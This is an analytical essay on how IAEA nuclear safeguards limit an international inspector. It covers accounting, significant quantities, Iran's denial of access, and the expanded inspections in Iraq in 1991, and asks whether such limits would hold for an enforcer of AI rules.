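# IAEA safeguards as a bounded international enforcer, and whether its limits would hold for an AI enforcer

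## What IAEA safeguards are and how an enforcer can be bounded

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organization in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not turn nuclear material into weapons. Safeguards are the legal and technical measures it uses to check this. Its inspectors count fuel assemblies, read ledgers, take samples and maintain cameras inside nuclear plants run by others. The IAEA listed 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025.

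Few international bodies reach as far into the territory of sovereign states as the IAEA. People who discuss an international body to enforce limits on advanced AI often take the agency as a model, some because of its reach and others because it has stuck to one subject despite that reach. This restraint could come from good design or from the agency having very little power to abuse.

### Two tasks and one treaty

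On 8 December 1953 the US president, Dwight Eisenhower, proposed to the UN General Assembly an agency that would spread civilian nuclear technology and oversee its use. Inspections began a little before the agency existed. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, trace them to countries that exported reactors and uranium and sent their own inspectors to check how buyers used them. The IAEA was founded in 1957 and gradually took over that work.

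The IAEA's Statute, its founding charter, gives the agency two tasks. The first, under Article II, is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". The second is to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its own help does not serve any military purpose. Article III extends safeguards to other arrangements between states only if the parties request it, and to a state's own nuclear activities only if that state requests it. It also requires the agency to observe the sovereign rights of states. Under the Statute, the agency therefore has no general authority to search for bombs and can inspect only where a government has agreed to it.

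The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) required most of the world to let the IAEA in. The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967. In Article II, all other parties promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek or accept help in making them. Article III covers how that promise is checked, and was harder to negotiate. When the United States and the Soviet Union tabled identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967, they left Article III blank.

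The safeguards in Article III.1 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty cover less than their stated purpose suggests. The article requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards aimed at "preventing diversion of nuclear energy" from peaceful uses to weapons. The safeguards apply to "all source or special fissionable material", which means uranium, plutonium and thorium in certain forms. Centrifuge designs, trained engineers and bomb physics are all part of nuclear energy on any ordinary reading, but the safeguards don't apply to them because they aren't nuclear material.

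Nobody recorded why the drafters focused safeguards on nuclear material. Carlson and colleagues infer two reasons: the drafters wrote down what the agency could verify at the time, and no one can build a nuclear weapon without nuclear material anyway. The second reason matters more, because many things are easy to count but useless to control. Nuclear material is countable and every route to a bomb requires it, so the drafters could narrow the inspectors' task while giving up fairly little. The drawback is that counting material only partly covers weaponization, the work of turning it into a working explosive.

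The NPT is also narrower than the Statute, because it forbids only nuclear explosives, while the Statute rules out "any military purpose". A non-nuclear-weapon state may therefore lawfully take material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine, under an arrangement with the agency.

For the working rules, a committee in which nearly 50 states took part met 82 times between June 1970 and March 1971. Its product is a model agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which everyone in the field calls by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Three of its paragraphs matter most:

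- Paragraph 1 is the state's undertaking to accept safeguards on all source or special fissionable material in its peaceful nuclear activities.
- Paragraph 2 is the agency's matching "right and obligation" to ensure that those safeguards apply. Both paragraphs confine the exercise to one "exclusive purpose", verifying that the material does not go to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives.
- Paragraph 28 supplies the operational target: "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and deterrence through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is roughly what one bomb would take, 8 kg in the case of plutonium.

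Paragraph 28 also covers diversion "for purposes unknown", so the agency does not have to prove that missing plutonium went into a weapon, which inspectors could hardly ever do.

Safeguards agreements come in three kinds. A comprehensive safeguards agreement follows INFCIRC/153 and covers all nuclear material in peaceful use in a state; 182 were in force in 2024. An item-specific agreement covers only the materials, plants or equipment listed in it, and applies in India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT. A voluntary offer agreement covers civilian facilities that one of the five nuclear-weapon states has volunteered. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access. The protocol dates from the years after inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme.

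### One routine inspection

At a power reactor in a state with a comprehensive agreement, most of the work happens before an inspector arrives. The state keeps national accounts of its nuclear material, and the agency audits those accounts instead of building a rival set. The state sends in the design of the reactor. It reports changes in its stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur, and sends a full balance within 30 days of each physical stocktaking. For accounting purposes every plant consists of one or more "material balance areas", and the sum for each area is a shopkeeper's:

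material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − removals) − closing stock as measured

A fuel factory that starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, takes in 300 kg and ships 350 kg should hold 450 kg. If the closing measurement is 449 kg, one kilogram is unaccounted for, and the question is whether measurement error could explain it. Paragraph 30 of INFCIRC/153 makes the unaccounted-for amount, stated with its limits of accuracy, the formal technical conclusion of the agency's verification. Reactors are easier to verify than factories because their fuel comes in separate assemblies that inspectors can count.

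The state has largely settled the terms of a visit in advance. It has already accepted each inspector by name and can object to any of them later. The agency normally gives a week's notice before visiting a reactor, although it may make some routine visits unannounced. On routine visits, inspectors have access only to the plant's records and to the "strategic points" listed in a side agreement between the state and the agency. State officials may accompany them. Inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to the staff, so they have to ask if they need a crane moved.

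Inside, inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, then check that the material is there. The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* compares this to auditing a bank. At the pond where spent fuel cools, inspectors count the fuel assemblies, which can number in the thousands at a big old reactor. They use a viewing device that detects Cherenkov radiation, the blue glow that spent fuel gives off in water. According to an older IAEA article, a power-plant inspection takes four hours if things go smoothly and ten if they don't. At other kinds of plant, inspectors weigh containers, point radiation detectors at them, or take small samples for the agency's laboratories in Seibersdorf, Austria.

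Seals and cameras provide monitoring between inspections. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* describes one type of seal with a unique pattern, which inspectors photograph when they fit the seal and compare with a new image on their next visit. If the seal is intact and the camera has recorded nothing unusual, the previous count still stands. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge". If that continuity is lost, inspectors have to measure again, which requires renewed access to the site.

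By the IAEA's own figures, inspectors spend more than 14,000 days a year in the field. In Vienna, the Secretariat, the agency's staff under its Director General, compares the field results with the state's reports, satellite images and other open sources. Once a year it draws a conclusion about each state and reports it to the Board of Governors, the 35-state body that directs the agency. For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the Secretariat will conclude at most that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state also has an Additional Protocol in force and the evaluation is complete, the Secretariat can conclude that *all* nuclear material did, which is known as the broader conclusion. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that in 2025, 75 states had the broader conclusion and 63 had the protocol in force but the evaluation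 unfinished.

### From suspicion to the Security Council

When the agency finds a discrepancy in a state's figures, it first asks the state to explain, and most discrepancies presumably have ordinary explanations. If the explanation fails, Article XII.C of the Statute requires the inspectors to report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The inspectors and the Director General are international civil servants, and the Statute bars them from taking instructions from any government. The Board is made up of governments, and only it can find a state in non-compliance, by a majority of members present and voting. It then calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and reports the matter to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council.

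Under the Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance that it has found. But under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, if the Board concludes that the agency cannot confirm the absence of diversion, it "may" report this after giving the state every reasonable chance to reassure it. The governments on the Board therefore have a choice when assurance is missing, which is much easier to establish than a breach and is also what inspectors are more likely to find.

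The agency's own penalties are weak. The Board can cut off technical assistance and call for the return of supplied materials. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, can suspend an offender's membership privileges by a two-thirds majority. A government that has decided to build a bomb could probably tolerate these penalties. Heavier penalties are up to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorize force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Any of the Council's five permanent members, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, can veto such measures.

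The recent dispute with Iran clearly shows that the IAEA cannot force a state to admit inspectors. Iran has refused them access to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. A year later the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the material there. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by four governments, includes 440 kg of highly enriched uranium in the material about which the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Western governments were still accusing Tehran of "stonewalling" at the Board on 19 November 2026. In those seventeen months the Secretariat could only ask for access, report, and withhold its annual conclusion.

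### Six places to put a limit

An enforcer designed to be strong in one domain and absent from all others can be limited in at least six ways. The IAEA has some form of each.

| Bound | What it restricts | The IAEA's version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | The things and conduct the body may investigate | Nuclear material and its diversion to explosives |
| States covered | The governments under its rules | States with a safeguards agreement, on differing terms |
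| Access | The places, records and people that inspectors can reach in a covered state | Strategic points and accounts on routine visits; more with an Additional Protocol |
| Coercive power | What the body can do to a state that refuses | Reports, loss of assistance, loss of membership privileges |
| Resources | Money, staff and equipment | Some 275 inspectors for over 1,300 facilities and other locations; a two-thirds vote on the budget |
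| Staff discretion | What officials may decide without asking governments | A Director General under the Board's control; ceilings on inspection effort at each type of plant |

The limits on an enforcer can vary independently. The IAEA Statute and INFCIRC/153 cover the same agency and subject but grant very different access. Article XII of the Statute gives inspectors, on projects where it applies, access "at all times to all places and data" that the safeguards require, while INFCIRC/153 restricts routine inspectors to strategic points.

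The bounds also differ in whether they limit the enforcer's scope, meaning what it may do, or its effectiveness, meaning how well it can do it. Imagining a limit lifted can show which kind it is. With ten times its budget, the IAEA would count the same uranium more often, but it would still have no authority to audit a vaccine factory. If its subject-matter limit were removed and its budget stayed the same, it could investigate vaccines, missiles and microchips, but it would do so badly. Subject matter is a limit on scope almost by definition. Money and coercive power mainly govern effectiveness, and so does the list of states covered, since a missing state leaves a gap in coverage without changing the subjects the agency may investigate.

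Access and staff discretion are harder to classify. The right to enter a workshop that contains no uranium helps inspectors catch a hidden programme, but it also lets them see much that is unrelated to their work.

An enforcer can seem restrained when it is only weak, and the distinction matters for an AI enforcer because of the risk of mission creep, the growth of an institution's activities beyond the purpose it was given. Governments might want to use a body that can inspect and shut down data centres anywhere for other ends, such as policing speech or protecting their own firms, and once the inspectors and legal powers exist, each further use takes little extra effort. The IAEA looks like a counterexample, because its powers grew considerably after 1991 but stayed tied to nuclear material. Whether a designer could safely give an AI enforcer more money, access and perhaps even force depends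 on why the IAEA stayed narrow. If the subject-matter limit was enough by itself, these additions would not widen the mandate. But if the agency was too poor and too dependent on consent to do anything else, they would remove the restraint.

Worries about an overly powerful inspectorate date back to the start of comprehensive safeguards. Carlson and colleagues quote a view from the system's early decades that "a kind of international police organization with inspectors roaming around in sovereign States" was "universally unacceptable". There was also a practical reason to limit inspections. The agency believed its methods could not detect a wholly separate secret programme, and it relied on states with their own means of detection to pass on what they found. Both reasons favoured restraint, so their effects cannot be separated in the early record. The agency has also never had coercive power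 of its own. Its history is evidence of how well a subject-matter limit holds as information and access expand, but arguments about the harder case, an enforcer that can compel, must rest partly on other grounds.

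## Significant quantities and timeliness goals

The IAEA has set numbers for how much missing nuclear material would matter and how soon inspectors would have to notice. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the agency cannot rule out that one nuclear explosive could be made. A timeliness goal is the time within which the agency aims to detect the diversion of that amount. Together, these numbers largely determine how often inspectors visit a plant, how many containers they check, and when they can stop.

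### The values and where they come from

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts from it | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Separated highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
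| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | One year |
| Depleted uranium or thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | One year |

The quantities and conversion times come from the IAEA's current safeguards glossary, published in 2022, and match those in the 2001 edition. The timeliness goals come from the 2001 edition, and Carlson and colleagues still listed them in 2020. Both sets of figures go back to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, an expert panel that advises the agency.

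Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Ten tonnes of natural uranium therefore contain about 70 kg of uranium-235, close to the 75 kg for low-enriched uranium. Both figures are much higher than the 25 kg for highly enriched uranium because the material still needs enriching, which leaves some uranium-235 in the waste. Two spent fuel assemblies from a common type of power reactor contain about one significant quantity of plutonium.

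The timeliness goals roughly follow the conversion times, which pessimistically assume that the state already has every plant it needs to process the material, has rehearsed with dummy parts, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb, so that it only has to turn the diverted material into metal components. But a goal can be longer than the conversion time. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have finished parts in ten days, almost three weeks before the next monthly visit. The agency may also set longer goals for a state with the broader conclusion, and it now relies on uniform inspection criteria mainly for states that have no tailored inspection plan. According to FDD (2017), a Washington research institute, the agency scored itself on both the quantity and timeliness goals in its evaluation for 2000, but in practice gave more weight to quantity,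 which mattered more to its conclusions about diversion.

Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.60). At 25 kg per significant quantity, that is about 10.6 significant quantities, or one for roughly every 42 kg of the stockpile. The material is highly enriched and has never been in a reactor, so inspectors should check it every month, but they cannot do so while Iran keeps them out.

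The 20% enrichment threshold has a large effect on these calculations. A tonne of uranium at 19% contains 190 kg of uranium-235, which is 2.5 significant quantities with a detection goal of one year. At 21%, the same tonne contains 210 kg, which is 8.4 significant quantities with a goal of one month. This small rise in enrichment more than triples the number of potential bombs the agency counts and cuts the time it has to detect a diversion to a twelfth.

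### How many containers to check

Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. Someone who wants 8 kg has to empty at least four of them. The agency calculates how many cans to check with this formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of cans, D is the smallest number a thief would have to empty, and β is the acceptable risk of missing every emptied can. If N is 100, D is 4 and the detection probability is 90%, then β is 0.1, and the number of cans to check, n, is 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or 44 after rounding up. The agency also uses detection probabilities of 50% and 20%, which would require checking 16 and 6 cans respectively.

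The sample-size calculation assumes that the inspector's instrument always recognises an empty can. A thief could instead take a little from many cans, so inspectors divide their sample between quick checks for missing contents and slower, more precise measurements. In either case, once the calculated number of cans have passed inspection, the inspector has no statistical reason to check another.

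### What a large plant can hide

At a reprocessing plant, workers dissolve spent fuel in acid and extract the plutonium. Unlike plutonium stored in a can, it moves through the plant, first as a liquid and then as a powder. Some of it sticks to equipment or goes out with the waste. Every measurement has an error, so the material unaccounted for is almost never exactly zero, even when no one has diverted any.

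A plant might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and calculate its material balance annually. The IAEA's glossary lists the expected uncertainty of a balance at such a plant as 1%, a figure based on operating experience from the 1970s. One standard deviation would then be 80 kg, so if nobody steals anything, about two-thirds of annual balances will fall within 80 kg of zero.

The agency has to choose a figure above which it raises the alarm. If it accepts false alarms in 5% of years, the alarm belongs at 1.645 standard deviations:

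1.645 × 80 kg ≈ 132 kg

A theft of exactly 132 kg would set off this alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For detection with 95% confidence, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations higher:

(1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

That is about 33 significant quantities. The annual balance gives little protection against a small theft. By the same arithmetic, if someone took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%.

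Lyman (2005) reports in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this calculation in 1990 for the plant then planned at Rokkasho, Japan, and got 246 kg. The IAEA had used the formula to set a relaxed target for large plants, based on what measurement could achieve there, but the term had disappeared from its criteria by 1991. Some observers took this as a return to the stricter standard. Lyman suspects it also concealed how poorly conventional accounting performed.

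Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, also thinks the agency is too afraid of false alarms, and compares its caution with the many needless searches that passengers accept at airports. The comparison has some force, but tolerating more false alarms would help little here. With false alarms in 20% of years, the plant could still lose about 199 kg, or 25 significant quantities, before the chance of detection reached 95%. At the 1% rate that the current glossary gives as an example, it could lose about 318 kg. False alarms also do more harm in this field than at an airport. At a 5% rate, an agency that closed 20 such balances a year would expect to wrongly suspect one government each year.

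### Shorter periods, seals and cameras

More frequent accounting helps more. If the plant closed its books every month, each balance would cover about 667 kg, the standard deviation would be 6.7 kg, and the detectable loss would fall to about 22 kg. This best case ignores the error in measuring material in the pipes at each closing. The agency calls this approach near-real-time accountancy. The operator keeps running records of the material and its measurement errors, and the agency can draw up balances far more often than once a year.

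Slow theft is harder to catch this way. Someone who takes 8 kg over a year removes only 0.67 kg a month, far below the monthly threshold. If the measurement errors are random, they partly cancel when the twelve balances are added up, and the smallest loss detectable over the year is about 76 kg. But a badly calibrated instrument errs in the same direction every month. If all the error were of that kind, the smallest detectable loss would be 263 kg again.

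Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, aimed to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium within a month. In 2001 Euratom and the operator of Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant described near-real-time accounting there as fully operational. According to Lyman, a pipe beside one of the plant's measuring tanks later began to leak, and nobody noticed for eight months. By the time the operator confirmed the leak, the spilled liquid contained an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, or almost 24 significant quantities. The accounting staff noticed the problem before anyone saw it on the safety instruments, several of which were faulty.

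Seals and cameras don't depend on throughput. A camera above the only door of a plutonium store will record a removal just as well at a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year as at one that handles 80 kg. The US Office of Technology Assessment, in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), concluded that judging safeguards by measurement precision alone understates them. It added that the contribution of the other methods is very hard to quantify, so the IAEA can state a detection probability for its accounting but can hardly state one for the whole system. When a seal breaks or a camera fails, the agency's rule is to measure the material again, which at a large plant means relying on the imprecise material balance.

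Such questions can stay open for years. At a Japanese fuel factory in Tokai, plutonium powder collected inside the sealed boxes where staff handled it, and by 1994 the material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg. The operator's instruments could measure the residue only to within about 15%, or 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, but the operator refused until an American advocacy group made the discrepancy public. The clean-up cost $100 million and brought the figure below 10 kg by late 1996. Nothing in the case points to theft, but for years the agency could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb, and its one-month timeliness goal did not speed up the answer.

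### Whether 8 kg is too much

All of these calculations depend on the significant quantity being right. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, a study for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the agency's figures are too high because a competent designer can make a bomb with less. Estimates from the period put the plutonium needed for an explosion of 1 to 20 kilotons at 1 to 8 kg, depending mainly on the designer's skill. The plutonium cores of modern thermonuclear warheads typically contain only 2 to 4 kg. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, so the agency's plutonium figure appears to be based on a 1945 design, with an allowance for waste.

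The IAEA has kept its figures. In both its 2001 and current glossaries, it describes a significant quantity as an approximate amount that allows for unavoidable losses in conversion and manufacturing and should not be confused with a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. The allowance for losses answers part of the criticism, because a state that wants 4 kg in a finished core has to start with more. But it would need 8 kg only if half of the material were lost.

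The agency's assumptions are also hard to reconcile with each other. It bases its time limits on a state that has hidden plants and has tested every other part of the weapon, but it seems to base its quantities on a much less capable designer. The year it allows for low-enriched uranium is also questionable. Uranium enriched to 4.5%, an ordinary grade for reactor fuel, has already had about 71% of the enrichment work needed to reach 80%, and a state with enough centrifuges could do the rest in far less than a year.

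A better argument for keeping the figures is practical. If the significant quantity for plutonium were 4 kg, the inspector in the store would have to check 69 cans instead of 44 for the same confidence. At a large reprocessing plant, where annual accounting cannot detect a loss of even 8 kg, the change would only make the shortfall look worse, since a loss of 263 kg would count as 66 bombs instead of 33. The Office of Technology Assessment also points out that a state can get past any threshold by taking the same amount over a longer period, although the delay has some value. Cochran and Paine have the stronger case on the physics, and the agency's numbers are easier to defend as a way to ration inspections than as an estimate of what a bomb requires.

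### Whether the numbers keep the agency narrow

The numbers do restrain inspectors at a plant they know about. Governments can read the formulas and work out how much checking is reasonable. INFCIRC/153 also caps routine inspections according to the amount of material. The limit at a reactor is 50 person-days a year. At a plant with plutonium, it is 30 times the square root of the number of kilograms, and never below 450, so the plant in the example could face about 2,680 person-days a year. An inspector who wanted to stay longer would need grounds for a special inspection.

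This limits the inspectors' effort, and the limit would hold even if the numbers changed a lot. If the agency cut the significant quantity of plutonium to 1 kg, its inspectors would check 90 of the 100 cans, but they would still be looking only for plutonium. The unit keeps them to one subject, because nobody can express a missile or a virus in kilograms of uranium-235.

Reactors produce neptunium and americium as by-products. Either could in principle fuel a bomb, but neither is nuclear material under the IAEA's Statute. In 1999 the Board of Governors decided that the two elements needed monitoring, but it did not add them to the list of nuclear material. Under INFCIRC/153, any addition would have bound a state only once that state accepted it. The agency wrote to 39 states asking for information. It monitors both elements through voluntary arrangements and has not set a significant quantity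 for either.

The pessimistic assumption behind the time limits has probably also helped keep the agency's role narrow. Because the agency assumes that the rest of the bomb is ready, it can schedule inspections without finding out whether anyone is building one. Inspectors can justify returning the next month without investigating warhead design.

The numbers are much less useful away from declared sites. The agency has no records from a secret plant, so inspectors have nothing to check its stock against. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that making sure no such plants exist was probably more important than incremental improvements at declared ones. The IAEA now uses the significant quantity for that work too, as the end point when it maps how a state could acquire material for a bomb. But if inspectors visit a suspect building and find nothing, they have no formula for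 how many other buildings to visit.

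## Iraq in 1991: what inspectors missed and the powers they were then given

Under Iraq's comprehensive safeguards agreement, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha nuclear research centre near Baghdad in the 1980s. They found everything in order at the three facilities Iraq had declared there, two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists separated plutonium, converted uranium and tested enrichment machines for a bomb. The agency learned of this only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the ceasefire terms gave its inspectors far greater powers than any safeguards agreement did.

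### What Iraq built

In late 1981, a few months after Israel bombed a reactor that Iraq had bought from France, Iraq decided to enrich uranium in secret. Its preferred method was electromagnetic isotope separation, in which a machine sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than that of uranium-238, so the two collect in separate pockets. The United States had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way and later declassified much of the technology. According to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997), Iraq chose the method because published research described it well, the main equipment was not on export control lists, and the large, static machines suited inexperienced engineers.

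A Yugoslav firm won the contract for the first production plant, at Al Tarmiya north of Baghdad, in 1987. Iraqis built a copy on their own at Ash Sharqat, about 200 km north-west of the capital. Iraq wanted Al Tarmiya to produce 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, but when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990 the plant was at least a year behind schedule and would not have produced its first 15 kg before 1992. In *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, Dillon and Baute estimate that the two plants, once finished, would together have produced about 20 kg a year, enough for one implosion bomb. This is less than the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the agency defines as a significant quantity. Dillon and Baute successively led the agency's inspections in Iraq, so their estimate lends some support to the critics who think the official figure is too high.

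A third site, Al Atheer, was to develop and make the weapons themselves, and was still under construction in January 1991. The whole programme cost more than three billion dollars.

In mid-August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered a crash programme to build one bomb within six months. It would use highly enriched uranium from research-reactor fuel, all of which was under IAEA safeguards. Engineers planned a cascade of 50 centrifuges to enrich some of the uranium further. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* lists about 26 kg of uranium: almost 14 kg of fresh uranium from Russia, 11.9 kg of lightly irradiated uranium from France and another half a kilogram from France. Iraq meant to take the fuel just after the agency's routine inspection in November 1990.

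The work was already months late when coalition bombing stopped it in mid-January 1991. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, the IAEA later estimated that Iraq could have had enough material for a single low-yield device by the end of 1991. When inspectors returned in May, the fuel appeared to be intact. According to an IAEA article, some of it lay in pits, which Iraqi officials readily pointed out. This plan was the only part of the programme that material accounting was designed to catch, because it was the only part in which declared uranium would have gone missing.

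### Why inspectors saw none of it

A state's declaration can fail in two ways. It is incorrect if declared material is missing, and incomplete if the state has left something out. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history written largely at American national laboratories, conclude that before 1991 the agency gave almost all its attention to correctness. Iraq's programme fitted into the gaps that this left:

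- **Neighbouring buildings.** At Tuwaitha, routine inspectors could go only to the agreed strategic points inside the three declared facilities.
- **Early-stage uranium.** A fertilizer plant at Al Qaim produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate. Most safeguards procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, so Iraq did not have to report it.
- **Unfinished plants.** A state had to send in a plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Ash Sharqat and Al Atheer had not reached that point.
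- **Workshops and imports.** Factories that made magnets or centrifuge parts handled no nuclear material, and exporters had no duty to tell the IAEA about the equipment they sold to Iraq.

Most of the secret programme fell within the agency's mandate, which was tied to nuclear material. Only the workshops and the weapons design fell outside it. Al Tarmiya was already operating with uranium by the time of the war, in plain breach of Iraq's safeguards agreement. The inspectors missed it because they had no information about it and no routine access to it. Better information and access would therefore have exposed much of the programme without a broader mandate.

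Accounts differ on how much of this was the agency's own fault. Dillon and Baute call the failure inevitable and blame the safeguards system rather than the staff who applied it. Rosenthal and colleagues blame both the model agreement and the way the agency used it. Staff rarely rechecked a plant's design once it was running, and they did not read the press systematically. The second view is more convincing, partly because Dillon and Baute themselves say that press reports from the late 1980s should have aroused suspicion.

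The IAEA relied on governments to warn it about secret plants, but they did not. American aircraft bombed the Al Qaim plant on the third night of the air war. Kelley (2023) writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the United States knew the plant produced uranium, but the IAEA did not know this. At least one government also had suspicions about Al Tarmiya. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a tip would have helped much, because the agency would have needed far stronger evidence to justify a special inspection.

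### Resolutions 687, 707 and 715

The UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991. Iraq had to declare everything connected with nuclear weapons within 15 days and give it up, including its weapon-usable material. The Council asked the IAEA's Director General to inspect at once and to draw up a plan within 45 days for the "destruction, removal, or rendering harmless" of whatever inspectors found. It allowed another 45 days to carry out the plan. In August, Resolution 707 banned all nuclear activity in Iraq except the use of radioisotopes in medicine, farming and industry. In October, Resolution 715 approved a plan for long-term monitoring, with rights of access that Dillon and Baute describe as "far beyond anything that a state would voluntarily concede".

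The Director General gave the work to a new Action Team, which was outside the agency's normal structure and reported to him and to the Security Council. According to *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004), the team began with three professionals and borrowed the rest of its staff. A parallel body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, and provided the Action Team with transport and other support.

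Iraq tested these powers almost immediately. In June 1991 it obstructed the second inspection team at an army barracks where it had hidden enrichment equipment from Al Tarmiya. Governments had directed the team there using aerial or satellite images. After a visit by a delegation that included the Director General, Iraq admitted on 7 July that it had several enrichment projects, but not that they were for weapons. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war, says Iraq reported making half a kilogram of uranium enriched to 4% and maintained that it had never violated the NPT. *Does Iraq have the bomb?* (Hallam, 1991), an article by an Australian campaigner, reported that the United States was threatening that summer to resume bombing unless Iraq handed over its hidden material.

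The proof came from documents the team found during surprise visits to two Baghdad office buildings in late September 1991. American intelligence had identified the buildings, and about 90% of the inspectors were American. In the first building they found trunks of technical reports, which Iraqi officials seized and returned the next morning with some papers missing. But team members had hidden a few documents in their clothes, including a progress report that identified Al Atheer as the weapons plant. The second search led to a stand-off of several days before the Iraqis let the team leave with its papers.

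By November 1992, inspectors had overseen the destruction or disabling of more than 2,500 pieces of equipment, over 500 tonnes of special aluminium alloys and about 80 tonnes of high-strength steel. Workers demolished Al Atheer's key buildings under IAEA supervision, although Iraq did not admit their purpose until 1995. The last of the reactor fuel left for Russia in February 1994, almost three years into a job the Council had expected to take about three months.

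These powers let inspectors enter any building, but for four years they did not know to ask about the crash programme. They learned of it only in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and Iraq hurried to disclose what it expected him to reveal.

### Which limits changed

| Bound | Ordinary safeguards | Action Team in Iraq |
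|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Nuclear material | Anything that could contribute to a nuclear weapon |
| States covered | Every state with an agreement | Iraq |
| Access | Strategic points at declared sites | Any place, person or document |
| Coercive power | Reports and loss of assistance | Destruction of equipment, backed by sanctions and the threat of force |
| Resources | The agency's own budget and inspectors | Borrowed experts, UN aircraft, and proceeds from Iraqi oil |
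| Staff discretion | Supervision by the Board and caps on inspection effort | Near-total autonomy in the field, reporting to the Council |

Five of the six bounds loosened, and the team's work expanded as a result. By August 1998 its monitoring group had carried out almost 1,500 inspections, most of them unannounced, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998). Most of the later inspections were at non-nuclear sites such as chemical plants and machine-tool factories, and the team kept a database of machine tools across the country. From May 2002 the Council also had the agency review contracts for exports to Iraq. The agency read 9,965 contract communications in less than a year and found prohibited goods in nine. The Council even asked it to assess the humanitarian and economic effects of approving or refusing certain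 sales.

Iraq is the best evidence that the IAEA's usual restraint is imposed from outside. The first inspection under the new powers began six weeks after Resolution 687, and neither the agency's Statute nor the habits of its staff prevented it. The Security Council's inspections stopped in December 1998, and during the four-year gap an ordinary safeguards team visited Iraq under a narrower mandate. According to the IAEA, the team could check only the sealed stocks of uranium, and the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, said that such visits were no substitute for the Council's inspections.

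The Action Team had fewer restraints than the IAEA normally did, but it also relied on outside experts. Safeguards department staff tracked nuclear material, while the weapons and centrifuge specialists came mainly from the laboratories, armed forces and intelligence services of a few governments. Kelley, an American weapons engineer and the team's deputy leader, says that virtually all the American inspectors belonged to their country's intelligence community. Western officials briefed inspectors in Bahrain on their way into Iraq and questioned them on their way out. Much of the team's ability to inspect therefore depended on governments that had just defeated Iraq, and that ability did not extend to any other country.

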